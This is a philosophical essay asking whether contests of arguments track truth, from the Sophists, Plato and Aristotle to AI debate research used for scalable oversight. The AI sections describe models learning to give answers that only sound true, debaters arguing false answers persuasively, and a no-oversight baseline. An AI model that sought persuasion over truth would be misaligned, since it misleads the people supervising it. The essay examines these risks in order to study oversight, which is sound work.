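# Can adversarial argument reliably track truth? From the Sophists and Nietzsche to AI debate

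## What would it mean for a contest of arguments to track truth?

In a contest of arguments, two sides defend incompatible answers to a question and each tries to defeat the other. Usually a judge, who may be one person, a jury or a computer program, hears both sides and decides which is right. Common-law trials and competitive debates take this form. The Sophists taught this kind of argument for money in Greece in the fifth century BC. Friedrich Nietzsche wrote about the Greek love of contest in the nineteenth century, and since 2018 researchers have studied contests of arguments as a way to supervise artificial intelligence. People have long hoped that when both sides argue as hard as they can, the truth will come out.

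*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports debates about science-fiction stories, held before judges who had not read them. In one story, "The Cool War", a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans. One debater argued for the correct answer, that Pashkov wanted the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans. The other argued that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. Both debaters had the story and could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as verbatim. The judge overlooked part of the evidence for the scapegoat answer and, after the opening statements, lowered its probability from 50% to 30%. Pashkov's remark that "We favor any disturbance close to the United States" seemed to support the other answer explicitly. But the scapegoat side then quoted a later passage, in which Pashkov leaves an invoice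 he has stolen from the Cubans on the seat of a stolen car. The judge noticed that the other debater had contested none of this, and ended the debate at 99% for the scapegoat answer.

The judge in this experiment stands in for a person supervising an AI system that knows more than they do. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write and argue. Developers usually train it further by reward. People, or another model that imitates their judgments, score its answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Michael and colleagues point out that if the people scoring cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, the model learns to give answers that sound true. Research on how to solve this problem is called scalable oversight, and it looks for ways that people or weaker models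 can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

AI debate is one such method, in which two AI systems argue for opposed answers before a weaker judge. It assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", the central claim of *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). The judge is weaker because a stronger one could answer the question without a debate. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) justifies adding an opponent on the grounds that a weak evaluator may struggle to check what a very persuasive system tells it, and a second system may expose the inconsistencies.

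### Three claims about contests

People have claimed quite different things for contests of arguments, and evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for another.

The most familiar claim is that a contest reveals a truth that exists independently of it. Pashkov's motive was in the story before anyone argued about it. Goldman (2009), in *Social Epistemology*, takes the same view of trials. He holds that where the law is precise enough and the facts fall clearly on one side of it, the charge against a defendant is either true or false, and the court's main job is to determine which.

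A bolder claim is that the contest decides what counts as true. This is clearly true in a limited sense, since a guilty verdict makes a defendant guilty in law whatever he did. Some sociologists of science have gone much further and treated scientific facts as the product of negotiation among scientists. Goldman recalls that one of them, Bruno Latour, denied that the pharaoh Ramses II could have died of tuberculosis, because nobody had yet discovered the bacillus. Goldman replies by imagining that 273 biochemists accept some bacillus and 271 doubt it, and asking whether a majority of two would make it exist.

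*Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, by Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, describes two related but milder views from the theory of argument. One holds that an argument is good if it persuades its audience, and the other that it is good if no opponent in a regulated dialogue has a strategy that undermines it. These are standards for arguments, and a person can hold either without thinking that winning makes a conclusion true. If winning did make a conclusion true, the contest could never reach a false one, and there would be no independent truth for it to track.

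Other people value contests for benefits that a contest could provide even if its verdicts were no more accurate than a coin toss. Debating clubs train speakers. A court has to end a quarrel by some date, and losers may accept a decision more readily after a hearing. Listeners may come to understand both positions better, even if they vote for the wrong one. The logician Jaakko Hintikka, in work that Bricman and colleagues discuss, designed dialogues in which a player's payoff grows with the information in his final thesis, so that learning something matters more than beating an opponent.

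### Two meanings of tracking

If there is a truth to find, one way to judge a contest is to count how often its verdicts are correct. Goldman takes this approach. He evaluates social practices by the true beliefs they produce, and calls this measure "veritistic value". It comes in degrees, so believing a truth with 90% confidence is worth more than believing it with 70%. Applied to courts, the approach raises questions that someone could in principle answer by counting: how often convicted people are guilty, whether the adversary system of England and America does better than the magistrate-led system of continental Europe, and whether a different rule of evidence would help.

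We often do not know which verdicts were true, a problem that Goldman himself raised and that *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2012) takes up. Experimenters avoid it by choosing questions whose answers they already know, such as questions about a short story. They can then count the true verdicts, but their results may not carry over to questions that nobody can yet answer, where a weaker judge most needs help.

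The other way to judge a contest is to consider what would have happened had the facts been different. This approach comes from Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), whose account of knowledge gave "tracking" its philosophical sense. Nozick held that a true belief is knowledge only if it follows the truth across similar situations, so that the person would not have believed the claim had it been false. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Philosophical explanations* explains, a belief that is true by accident fails this condition because there is a close situation in which the person holds the same belief and is wrong. A contest of arguments passes the corresponding test if the winning claim would have lost had it been false.

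These two standards can give different results even when the probabilities are equal. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) considers two versions of a case in which a bus has caused harm. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. A court that found against the company would be right equally often in both versions, yet courts will typically accept the witness and refuse to rely on the market share. The difference is that if the bus had belonged to somebody else, the witness would probably have said so, whereas the company's share of the buses would have been the same.

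Enoch and colleagues give a practical reason to care about this kind of counterfactual. They do not think courts should value knowledge for its own sake, but they defend courts' distrust of statistical evidence by appeal to incentives. If a verdict would be the same whatever a person did, the prospect of it gives him no reason to behave well.

That argument applies directly to training by reward. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which an AI picks whichever answer it likes and the judge always believes it. The judge would do very well if the model happened to be truthful. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. But the judge would have believed a false answer just as readily, so OpenTrust gives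 a model no reason to be truthful and amounts to having no oversight. It therefore fails Nozick's test completely, although it passes Goldman's for as long as the model happens to be truthful.

The debate about Pashkov seems to pass both tests. If he had sold the arms only to trouble the Americans, the story would presumably not have contained a planted invoice. And because the software certified quotations, the scapegoat side could not have passed off an invented quotation as genuine.

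### Truth advantage

A contest's verdicts carry information only if there is a truth advantage, meaning that a side wins more often when its claim is true than when it is false, other things equal. Other things must be equal because a skilled debater may win with a bad case and some answers are easier to defend than others. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) therefore had AI debaters swap answers as they argued over the same collection of stories. They also gave each debater separate ratings for arguing correct and incorrect answers, on the Elo scale used for chess players, and used the gap to measure the advantage of holding the truth.

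Take a question with two answers, one of them true, and suppose that the true side wins 60% of the time. A side then wins 60% of its contests when it is right and 40% when it is wrong, a truth advantage of 20 percentage points. How sure should a judge who knows this record be that the winner is right? The rule, with *w* for the true side's win rate, is

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × *w* / (1 − *w*)

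If a judge starts at even odds and the true side wins 60% of the time, a win multiplies the odds that the winner is right by 1.5 and leaves the judge 60% sure. At a 76% win rate, a win multiplies those odds by a little more than three and leaves the judge 76% sure, and the truth advantage grows from 20 points to 52.

A win is weaker evidence of truth when the winning claim started out unlikely. In a thousand disputes where one side's claim has a 10% prior (its probability before anyone argues), that claim is true in 100 and false in 900. If the side that is right wins 76% of the time, the unlikely side wins 76 of the disputes in which it is right and 216 of those in which it is wrong, so it is right in only 26% of its 292 wins.

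| Prior of the side that wins | Confidence after its win, if true sides win 60% | Confidence after its win, if true sides win 76% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 26% |
| 50% | 60% | 76% |
| 90% | 93% | 97% |

In these lopsided disputes, a judge who always adopted the verdict would be right 76% of the time, while one who ignored the contest and always backed the favourite would be right 90% of the time. The true side would have to win nine contests in ten for a win to raise a 10% claim to even odds. This arithmetic assumes that the verdict reflects only the arguments, because a judge who had already allowed for the claim's improbability would otherwise be counting it twice. It also assumes that unlikely truths win as often as likely ones, which is doubtful. Finally, it uses only the result, and a judge who also sees that one side was left without a reply may have reason to revise the estimate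 much more.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a measure called the "agent score difference", which is based on a judge's degrees of belief instead of wins. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing an AI argue for it, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the false answer after hearing an AI argue for that one. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to one, because the judge hears the two arguments on separate occasions. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

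### Compared with what?

A debate's success rate has to be compared with how often the judge would have been right without the debate. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, AI judges who read a debate between two language models chose the right answer 76% of the time, and human judges 88%. Human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, while AI judges in the same position were right 48% of the time, about what guessing would give. So a contest that the true side won 60% of the time, a respectable rate in the arithmetic above, would have made those human judges no more accurate.

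But a debate also gives the judge quotations from a story they have not read, so any improvement over judging alone might come from the quotations rather than the opposing arguments. Researchers therefore also compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser, assigned the right or the wrong answer, argues for it while the judge asks questions. With one adviser, the human judges in the same experiment reached 78% accuracy and the AI judges 54%. Most of the human judges' improvement over judging alone therefore came with a single adviser, and adding an opponent raised their accuracy by another 10 points. For the AI judges, the adviser added only 6 points and the opponent added 22.

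An opponent can supply evidence that the other side leaves out, as the Pashkov question shows. Michael and colleagues also put the question to a judge who heard only a human adviser arguing for the American answer. The judge pressed hard, at one point asking what someone defending the other answer would cite. The adviser conceded that the Cubans were arrested with arms and called the scapegoat reading a tough sell, but never mentioned that Pashkov had planted the invoice. The judge suspected that evidence was missing but could not say what, and chose the false answer with 60% confidence. Across the experiment, judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies like this one.

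Consultancy has its own weakness as a baseline, because the adviser must argue the wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that this probably makes it a weak baseline, and on some tasks it found little or no advantage for debate over the judge alone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object more sharply that beating such an adviser shows only that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. That is useful to know if the real alternative is one expert who may or may not be honest, but the judge alone is the better comparison for deciding whether to hold a debate at all.

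### Verdicts, arguments and beliefs

Counting correct verdicts also ignores how confident the judge was. When two copies of GPT-4 debated the Pashkov question, the judge again chose the right answer, but with 65% confidence instead of 99%. Michael and colleagues captured this difference by scoring judges on the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Without the penalty, 99% scores about −0.01, 65% scores −0.62, and an undecided 50% scores −1. The misled judge who gave the correct answer 40% would score −1.32, not far below an undecided judge.

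The arguments in the AI debate were poor as well. The debaters kept returning to the same quotation, and the judge eventually called the exchange circular. This judge had started at 60% for the scapegoat answer, on the hunch that it "seems more like a government tactic", then stayed at 50% for most of the debate. We can't be confident that a different story would have changed the verdict. By contrast, anyone who reads the human debate can see the planted invoice, and could still see it if the judge had voted wrongly.

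Judges can be too confident even when most of their verdicts are right. In the human debates, judges who finished at least 95% sure of their answer were correct 88% of the time.

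## Did the Sophists think that opposed arguments reveal the truth?

The Sophists were professional teachers who travelled between the Greek cities, teaching public speaking and how to succeed in life. The best known were Protagoras of Abdera, Gorgias of Leontini, Hippias and Prodicus. They belonged to no organisation and shared no body of beliefs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011), so we cannot attribute one Sophist's view to all of them.

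Athenians had good reason to want such teaching. Citizens decided on war and peace in an assembly that any of them could address, and juries of several hundred heard most lawsuits. Litigants normally spoke for themselves, and the jurors voted straight after the speeches, without discussing the case. A man who spoke badly could lose his property or his life even if he had a good case.

Almost all of the Sophists' own writings are lost. Much of what we know about them comes from Plato, who wanted to show that his teacher Socrates was not a Sophist, and from Plato's pupil Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Protagoras* (2020) warns that hostility of some kind colours many, if not all, of the ancient reports about Protagoras. We also have some fragments and a few model speeches, but a speech written to display skill is poor evidence of what its writer believed about truth.

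### Two arguments on every matter

Diogenes Laertius, writing some six centuries after Protagoras, reports that Protagoras was the first to maintain that there are two opposed arguments on every matter, and credits him with the first public contests of argument. The Greek word for such a contest, *agon*, also covered athletics, drama and lawsuits, and audiences enjoyed the verbal kind as a sport. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Protagoras remarks that he would never have become famous if he had let his opponents dictate the rules. Plato's Hippias boasts that he regularly competed at question and answer at the Olympic Games and had never lost. His record was good evidence that he could debate, but much weaker evidence that his answers were true, since being right was presumably not the reason he always won.

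Scholars call the practice of opposing any given argument with another antilogic. George Kerferd, whose book *The Sophistic Movement* (1981) did much to change opinion about it, described it as a technique in which the speaker starts from one argument, perhaps an opponent's, and establishes a contrary one, so that the opponent must either accept both or abandon his original position. Nerczuk (2019), in *The Philosophical Basis of the Method of Antilogic*, emphasizes a point in Kerferd's account that earlier scholars had often missed: a single speaker could present both arguments. Disagreement between people was nothing new, but arguing both sides well is a skill that a teacher can sell.

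Plato shows Protagoras using a version of the technique on a poem. Simonides had written that it is hard to become good, and later in the same poem criticised the sage Pittacus for saying that it is hard to be good. Protagoras accuses the poet of contradicting himself, and the audience applauds. Socrates defends Simonides by arguing that becoming good and being good are different things. Protagoras may only have wanted the applause, but his attack forced Socrates to draw that distinction.

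Protagoras's most notorious promise was to make the weaker argument the stronger. The Greek adjectives can also mean "inferior" and "superior", and English writers long translated the phrase as making the worse cause appear the better, which makes the promise an admission of fraud. But the Greek phrase has no word for "appear". The promise also doesn't depend on his doctrine that man is the measure of all things.

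The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it hard to believe that he claimed to win every case, and just as implausible that he claimed only to make a weak case somewhat less weak. He may have claimed that, in suitable circumstances, he could find arguments that would make the weaker case the stronger one. Suppose that several eyewitnesses have identified Leon as a thief. The defence then shows that Leon has an identical twin, Pantaleon, who is a known thief and was in the area at the time. The case for Leon's innocence is now the stronger one, and the defence has made it so without cheating, even if Leon is guilty.

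On this reading, the promise is compatible with a truth advantage. The defence wins by producing evidence, which should generally be easier to find for innocent clients than for guilty ones. If Protagoras's pupils could help every client equally, whatever the facts, we could learn nothing about a client's guilt from an acquittal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Protagoras interprets the promise more mildly, as a promise to identify the argument that better suits the circumstances and make it persuasive.

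### Both sides and no verdict

An anonymous Greek work, the *Dissoi Logoi* or "Double Arguments", which T. M. Robinson translated in 1979, consists largely of opposed arguments about pairs such as good and bad or just and unjust. In the chapter on truth and falsehood, the author first argues that a true statement and a false statement are the same thing. Suppose someone accuses a man of robbing a temple. The statement is true if he did it, and the same statement is false if he did not. Or suppose people sitting in a row each say "I am an initiate", meaning someone admitted to secret religious rites. They all say the same thing, but only the one who is an initiate tells the truth. The author adds that he holds this view.

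He then argues that true and false statements are different. He would ask people who think they are the same whether their own statement is true or false. If they answer "false", they have given up their view. If they answer "true", then by their own account it is also false. Their view also implies that anyone who knows a man is honest must know that he is a liar.

Bailey (2008), in *Excavating Dissoi Logoi*, asks what the chapter's author means by *logos*, the Greek word for a statement or argument. It could refer to the sounds or marks a speaker produces, or to what they mean. This distinction largely settles the dispute. The same words can be true when one person says them and false when another does, as the row of initiates shows, but an accuser's claim about one man and one temple cannot be both true and false. A reader who sees this no longer has to choose between the two arguments,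 and has learned something from having both.

The author also mentions juries, in a sentence that translators read very differently. In Bailey's translation, it makes no difference what the jurors judge, because they were not present at the events. In Robinson's, it is important to ask the jurors for their judgment, and their absence from the events is an aside. The line is too obscure to support a theory of verdicts, but in both versions the author recognizes that jurors decide between accounts of something they did not see.

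It is hard to know how far this work represents the Sophists. The introduction to the *Dissoi Logoi* (1995) in a Cambridge collection of early Greek political thought reports that most scholars date it to around 400 BC. Bailey notes that others have dated it up to six hundred years later, because the only manuscripts accompany the works of Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic of the Roman period. He thinks it could be a serious and disappointingly bad treatise, a parody, a workbook for students learning to spot errors, or a sample of some Sophist's wares. The work's author is also not always neutral. He calls the reasoning behind the view that nobody can teach wisdom, which would have put every Sophist out of business, "exceedingly simple-minded".

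Antiphon's surviving *Tetralogies* argue both sides of imaginary homicide trials, each with two speeches for the prosecution and two for the defence. Antiphon was an Athenian orator. Some scholars identify him with a Sophist of the same name, and others have doubted that he wrote these speeches. In the first tetralogy, someone has attacked a man and his slave at night in a deserted place, and both have died.

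The prosecutor first argues that the killer was not a robber, because he left the victims' clothes behind. He then says that the accused was an old enemy of the dead man, who had recently sued him for embezzling two talents of sacred money, and that the slave named the accused before dying.

The accused replies that everybody knew of the feud, so he would have expected to be the chief suspect and had more reason than anyone to avoid the crime. Others who hated the victim could count on the accused to take the blame. Passers-by might have frightened robbers away before they could take the clothes. The slave was terrified and would have agreed to any name his masters suggested.

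The prosecutor answers each of these points. He says passers-by would have found the slave still conscious and asked him who had done it. If the certainty of suspicion could deter a man this desperate, it would also have deterred everyone with less to fear from the victim, and nobody would have committed the murder. Such crimes happen in secret, he says, so the jury must go by what was likely. In the final speech, the accused offers to hand over his slaves for questioning under torture, as Athenian practice allowed, to prove that he was at home that night, but Antiphon gives no verdict.

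Since the crime is imaginary, nobody can check which side was right. But we can apply Nozick's test and ask which arguments would have been available whatever had happened. The feud and the lawsuit would have existed even if a robber had killed the man. Like the Blue Bus Company's share of the buses, they may make the accusation more probable, but they don't depend on who was there that night. The slave's statement and the alibi might depend on that, but the defence argues that the statement was coached, and it produces the alibi only after the prosecutor's last speech, when he can no longer answer it.

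In the *Second Tetralogy* the two sides agree about what happened. A youth practising the javelin in a gymnasium hit and killed a boy who ran into its path, and they dispute which of the two caused the death. Plutarch reports that Protagoras once spent a whole day with the statesman Pericles discussing whether the javelin, the thrower or the umpires were responsible for a similar accident. Further evidence about the throw would not have settled that question. Bonazzi (2023), in *The Turn to Language*, observes that a doctor will name the javelin as the cause of death, while a judge will hold the thrower responsible. In such cases a contest of arguments can help people see what they disagree about, even if neither side has a hidden fact to uncover.

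### Speech as a force

Antiphon's speakers give the jury reasons, but Gorgias, in his *Helen*, describes persuasion in a way that makes reasons seem almost irrelevant. The speech defends Helen, whom the Greeks blamed for the Trojan War because she went to Troy with Paris. Gorgias argues that either the gods willed it, Paris took her by force, speech persuaded her, or she was in love, and that none of these would make her guilty.

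The case of persuasion needs the most defending. Gorgias calls speech "a great potentate" that can stop fear and produce joy, and compares its effect on the soul to that of drugs on the body. He concludes that a woman persuaded by speech is no more to blame than one carried off by a man. His examples include contests in which a single speech, written with skill but not truthfully meant, can delight and persuade a large crowd, and the disputes of philosophers, which show how a quick mind can change opinions.

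If persuasion worked like a drug, a contest would only show which speaker had the stronger effect on the audience. But Gorgias is defending Helen, and his argument would excuse anyone who acted on bad advice. He begins by calling truth the proper order of speech and ends by calling his own speech a "plaything". Barnes points out in *Gorgias on Speech and the Soul* that Gorgias claims in *On Not-Being* that speech cannot refer to anything but itself, which seems to contradict the power he gives it here. We should be slow to take either text as his considered theory.

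Gorgias says in the *Helen* that speech would not be as powerful if people remembered all of the past, were aware of everything in the present and could foresee the future. Because they cannot, he says, they mostly rely on opinion, which is unreliable. An audience that knew more would presumably be harder to sway.

### Plato's case against rhetoric

Plato objected that orators rely on the ignorance of their audiences. In his dialogue *Gorgias*, the title character boasts that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly to become the city's physician, the orator would get the post. Socrates asks whether this is true only of an ignorant audience, since the orator would not be more convincing than the doctor to people who know about medicine. Gorgias agrees, and Socrates concludes, in Jowett's translation, that "the ignorant is more persuasive with the ignorant than he who has knowledge".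 Later in the dialogue, Socrates imagines a cook prosecuting a doctor before a jury of children. The cook reminds them of the treats he has given them, and the doctor can only say that his bitter medicines were for their own good.

The contest for the post of physician pits a skilled orator who knows no medicine against a doctor who apparently speaks badly. The doctor's defeat shows that skill in speaking can outweigh knowledge, but not that knowing the truth is useless to someone who also speaks well. The jury of children is a harder problem, because training the doctor to speak might not be enough when he has to defend bitter medicine to judges who like sweets.

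Plato was even harsher about eristic, which is arguing to win by any means that works. In the *Euthydemus*, two brothers, Euthydemus and Dionysodorus, ask a boy called Clinias whether the wise or the ignorant learn. Dionysodorus whispers to Socrates that the boy will lose whichever he answers. Clinias says "the wise", and Euthydemus gets him to admit that pupils do not yet know what they are learning. Clinias then accepts that the ignorant learn, and Dionysodorus challenges that answer too by asking whether the clever boys or the others pick up a dictated lesson.

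The trick works because the same Greek verb means both "to learn" and "to understand". The brothers would have refuted either answer, so giving the true one was no advantage in their game. However, Plato is our only source for the pair, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether they existed.

Plato's alternative was dialectic. The introduction to Hackett's edition of the *Gorgias* describes it as a dialogue in which people seek the truth together by critically examining one another's views. Socrates asks someone for an opinion, gets him to agree to other claims, and shows that these contradict the opinion. He says in the *Gorgias* that he needs only one witness, the man he is talking to, and not the votes of a crowd. He also says he would rather be corrected than correct someone else.

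Even in a perfectly honest conversation of this kind, a contradiction shows only that at least one of the man's beliefs is false, not which one. An onlooker might also have trouble telling dialectic from what the Sophists did. Nerczuk reports that Kerferd counted Socrates's refutations as a use of antilogic, and held that Plato considered antilogic neither good nor bad in itself but condemned eristic outright. Richard Robinson had remarked in 1941 that Plato tended to apply both "antilogic" and "eristic" to whatever he considered bad method at the moment.

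### Aristotle on why truth should win

Aristotle had a higher opinion of audiences. In the *Rhetoric* he writes that what is true and just is naturally stronger than its opposite. He thinks people have enough natural ability to recognise the truth and usually reach it, and that true claims are, as a rule, easier to prove and more persuasive. This comes very close to claiming a truth advantage. On the usual reading, he blames wrong court decisions on speakers who had truth on their side but failed to use it. He concludes that honest people should study rhetoric. They should also practise arguing both sides, though without trying to persuade anyone of what is wrong, because this helps them see how matters really stand and answer opponents who argue unfairly.

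In the *Second Tetralogy*, Antiphon has the dead boy's father claim the opposite of what Aristotle does, complaining that truth is "less guileful and therefore less convincing" than the subtleties of the defence. The two views may not conflict, because Aristotle is asking which side is easier to argue, while the father is protesting that his opponent is the better speaker.

Aristotle used Protagoras's promise as an example of a fallacy that a trained opponent should catch. A weak man on trial for assault can argue that he would be unlikely to attack someone stronger. But a strong man can also argue that he is unlikely to have done it, because everyone would suspect him. Aristotle replies that only the weak man's defence rests on a real probability. Strong men are generally more likely to commit assault, and the strong man's guilt looks unlikely only if we consider a special circumstance,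 that he expected to be a suspect. Aristotle thought people were right to be indignant at Protagoras for using such arguments. The accused in Antiphon's murder case uses the same defence, and his prosecutor gives the good reply that it would clear every possible suspect.

Aristotle blamed some wrong verdicts on the audience rather than on poor advocacy. He thought some audiences cannot follow a proof even from someone with exact knowledge. Jurors have to decide quickly, and friendship, hatred or self-interest can cloud their judgment. Making a juror angry, he says, is like bending a ruler before using it. These observations are sensible, but they make his claim about truth hard to test. Whenever the true side loses, he can blame either the speakers or the audience, and he never says how often the true side wins.

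### Nearer the truth, or no nearer

Later philosophers who argued both sides of every question disagreed about what this achieved. Cicero, the Roman orator and statesman, followed the sceptics who had taken over Plato's school, the Academy. In his *Academica* (45 BC), he explains that they argue both sides to draw out something that is true or as near to the truth as possible. He adds in the *Tusculan Disputations* that arguing both sides is the best training for a speaker.

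Cicero did not expect such arguments to produce certainty or even agreement. In *On the Nature of the Gods*, an Epicurean and a Stoic each present their school's theology, and a member of the Academy criticises both. At the end, Cicero says that the Stoic's case seemed to him closer to the truth, while the Epicurean preferred the critic's.

Sextus Empiricus, a doctor who probably lived in the second century AD, describes a different result in his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. For him, scepticism is the ability to set arguments and appearances against each other until they seem equally convincing. The inquirer then suspends judgment, and peace of mind follows. If someone infers from the order of the heavens that the gods look after the world, the sceptic replies that good people often suffer while bad people prosper. When he cannot find a reply, he points out that nobody had found his opponent's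 argument before the founder of that school was born, so there may be a counterargument that nobody has found yet.

This last move works equally well against every argument, sound or unsound, so it cannot help anyone tell which arguments are sound. Sextus also admits, towards the end of the *Outlines*, that the sceptic uses weighty or weak arguments according to how firmly a person holds his opinions, just as a doctor gives strong remedies to severely ill patients and mild ones to the rest. If a skilled arguer has chosen his arguments so that the two sides will balance, the balance is evidence of his skill but little evidence about the question. Cicero allows one side to seem nearer the truth, but he has no independent way to check whether it is.

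Sextus used opposed arguments, as Protagoras had. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he refused to be associated with Protagoras because he considered him a dogmatist.

### What the Sophists were trying to do

No surviving text shows a Sophist claiming, as Cicero did, that arguing both sides brings people nearer the truth. Scholars have disagreed about whether the Sophists argued both sides for any purpose other than winning.

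The hostile reading is as old as the Sophists. In Aristophanes's comedy *Clouds*, a man in debt wants his son to learn the unjust argument so that the family can escape its creditors. Nerczuk describes a long tradition of scholars who equated antilogic with eristic, including Friedrich Ueberweg, who in the nineteenth century called it a "pseudo-dialectic procedure". Some evidence supports this reading. The Sophists sold their skills to people with lawsuits to win, Hippias boasted of his victories, and one of the titles attributed to Protagoras is *The Art of Eristic*. But ancient authors did not always choose their own titles, and *Clouds* places the unjust argument in the school of Socrates. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates complains that people accuse him too of making the weaker argument the stronger, which they evidently said of anyone who argued uncomfortably well.

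The English historian George Grote defended the Sophists in his *History of Greece* in 1850. He argued that they were a profession, not a school with a doctrine, and that they taught young men what an active citizen needed to know. He thought their bad name came largely from readers who had taken Plato's side. Nietzsche later complained that Grote had made them too respectable. Kerferd strengthened the defence up to a point by separating antilogic from eristic. But if antilogic is a neutral technique, an honest inquirer and a cheat can both use it, so we can't tell which a given Sophist was from the fact that he used it.

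Bonazzi argues more directly that the Sophists used opposed arguments to examine hard questions as well as to win, and that they relied on arguments from likelihood because the truth is often unclear. Gorgias's *Helen*, for example, explores how emotion and persuasion work in far more detail than her defence requires. The day Protagoras spent with Pericles also suggests an interest beyond winning, since neither man seems to have had a case to win. But Plutarch says that Pericles's son spread the story to make people laugh at his father, so it may be exaggerated.

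Even on this generous view, the Sophists were not using contests to find out which side was right. Bonazzi thinks that Protagoras's discussions were not meant to reach a single answer, and that for Protagoras the best speech was the one that suited the situation. His pupils gained a better grasp of the question and practice in arguing about it, and neither benefit depends on the right side winning.

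The closest thing to a claim about truth comes from the defence in Antiphon's javelin case, where the thrower's father tells the judges that they must look for the true facts "in what is said". But he is trying to save his son with arguments he admits are subtle, and both sides already agree on how the victim died.

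## If truth is relative, what is there for a contest to find?

Protagoras taught his pupils to argue both sides of a question, yet he began his book *Truth* by declaring that "man is the measure of all things", of what is and of what is not. If he meant that every opinion is true for the person who holds it, it is hard to see what his pupils had to argue about. The book apparently had a second title, *Knockdown Arguments*, which is odd for a work whose first sentence seems to rule out refuting anyone.

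Little else of the book survives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Protagoras describes it as a display piece meant to attract pupils, and says he may have made the sentence ambiguous on purpose. Our main source for what the sentence means is Plato's *Theaetetus*, a dialogue about what knowledge is, which Harold Fowler translated in 1921. The dialogue is set in 399 BC, about twenty years after Protagoras died, so Socrates has to speak on his behalf as well as argue against him.

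Socrates first takes the sentence to mean that things are, for each person, as they appear to that person. If the same wind feels cold to one person and not to another, Protagoras would have us say that it is cold for the first and not for the second, instead of asking whether the wind itself is cold. Socrates later extends this from sensations to beliefs of every kind. The result is relativism about truth, the view that a claim is true only for a person, group or standpoint.

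Later in the dialogue the city becomes the measure, so whatever a city considers just is just for that city for as long as it thinks so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Sophists points out that this conflicts with the claim about individuals. For example, someone might believe that infanticide is wrong while living in a city whose laws and customs allow it. His belief is true for him if each person is the measure, but if the city is, he is mistaken and would become right if the city changed its laws.

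Plato's Protagoras is not a relativist about advantage. Socrates says that nobody would dare to claim that a law is sure to benefit a city just because the city expects it to. A city that breaks its treaties may be wrong to think this serves its interest.

We can't be sure how much of this Protagoras believed. Aristotle and Democritus understood him to mean that every individual's beliefs are true. Plato may have added the views about cities and advantage, because his Socrates introduces them while trying to make the doctrine as defensible as he can.

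### The disappearing disagreement

Suppose Anna feels cold in the wind and Ben feels warm. On the relativist's account, the wind is cold for Anna and warm for Ben. Both claims can be true at once, just as a door can be on Anna's left and on Ben's right, so Anna and Ben don't have the incompatible answers that a contest of arguments needs. If they ask a third person to judge, she can tell them how the wind feels to her, but that conflicts with neither claim.

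Ancient sources also credit Protagoras with the saying that it is impossible to contradict. This fits the picture, because if people's claims are only about how things are for them, two people can seem to contradict each other but never do. In the *Theaetetus*, Plato has Socrates say that if every opinion is right, then examining and trying to refute one another's opinions, as Socrates spends his life doing, is "tedious and blatant folly". He also asks why anyone should pay Protagoras for lessons.

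But Protagoras also maintained that there are two opposed arguments on every matter, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds inconsistent with relativism of either kind. The claim that it is shameful in Athens for girls to exercise naked does not oppose the claim that it is not shameful in Sparta. The encyclopedia suggests reading the saying more loosely, as meaning that a great many questions have two sides. That looser claim would have been enough for Protagoras to teach antilogic.

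If the city is the measure, some contests have a truth to find again. Two Athenians who disagree about what Athens considers just are making incompatible claims, and one of them is wrong. But suppose they are debating in the assembly whether to change the law. According to the view Socrates describes, the common opinion "becomes true at the time when it is adopted". The winning side would then be right because it won the vote, and its victory would not be evidence that it had been right beforehand.

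### Does relativism refute itself?

Socrates's best-known argument tries to turn the doctrine against itself. Erginel (2009), in *Relativism and Self-Refutation in the Theaetetus*, sets out what it appears to be:

1. Every belief is true.
2. Some people believe that (1) is false.
3. So it is true that (1) is false.
4. So (1) is false.

Protagoras could hardly deny the second step. Socrates asks Theodorus, a mathematician who had been Protagoras's friend, whether other people ever think Theodorus's opinions are false. Theodorus replies that countless people do, and that they give him "all the trouble in the world".

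The reasoning is valid, but its first step is not what Protagoras claimed. He claimed that every belief is true for the person who holds it. If we put the qualifier back, the argument becomes:

1. Every belief is true for the person who holds it.
2. Socrates believes that (1) is false.
3. So (1) is false for Socrates.

Protagoras can accept this and go on believing his doctrine, which is still true for him. Gregory Vlastos, a historian of philosophy, thought Plato left out the qualifier by accident. Erginel finds this hard to believe, because Plato states the doctrine carefully just before the argument begins.

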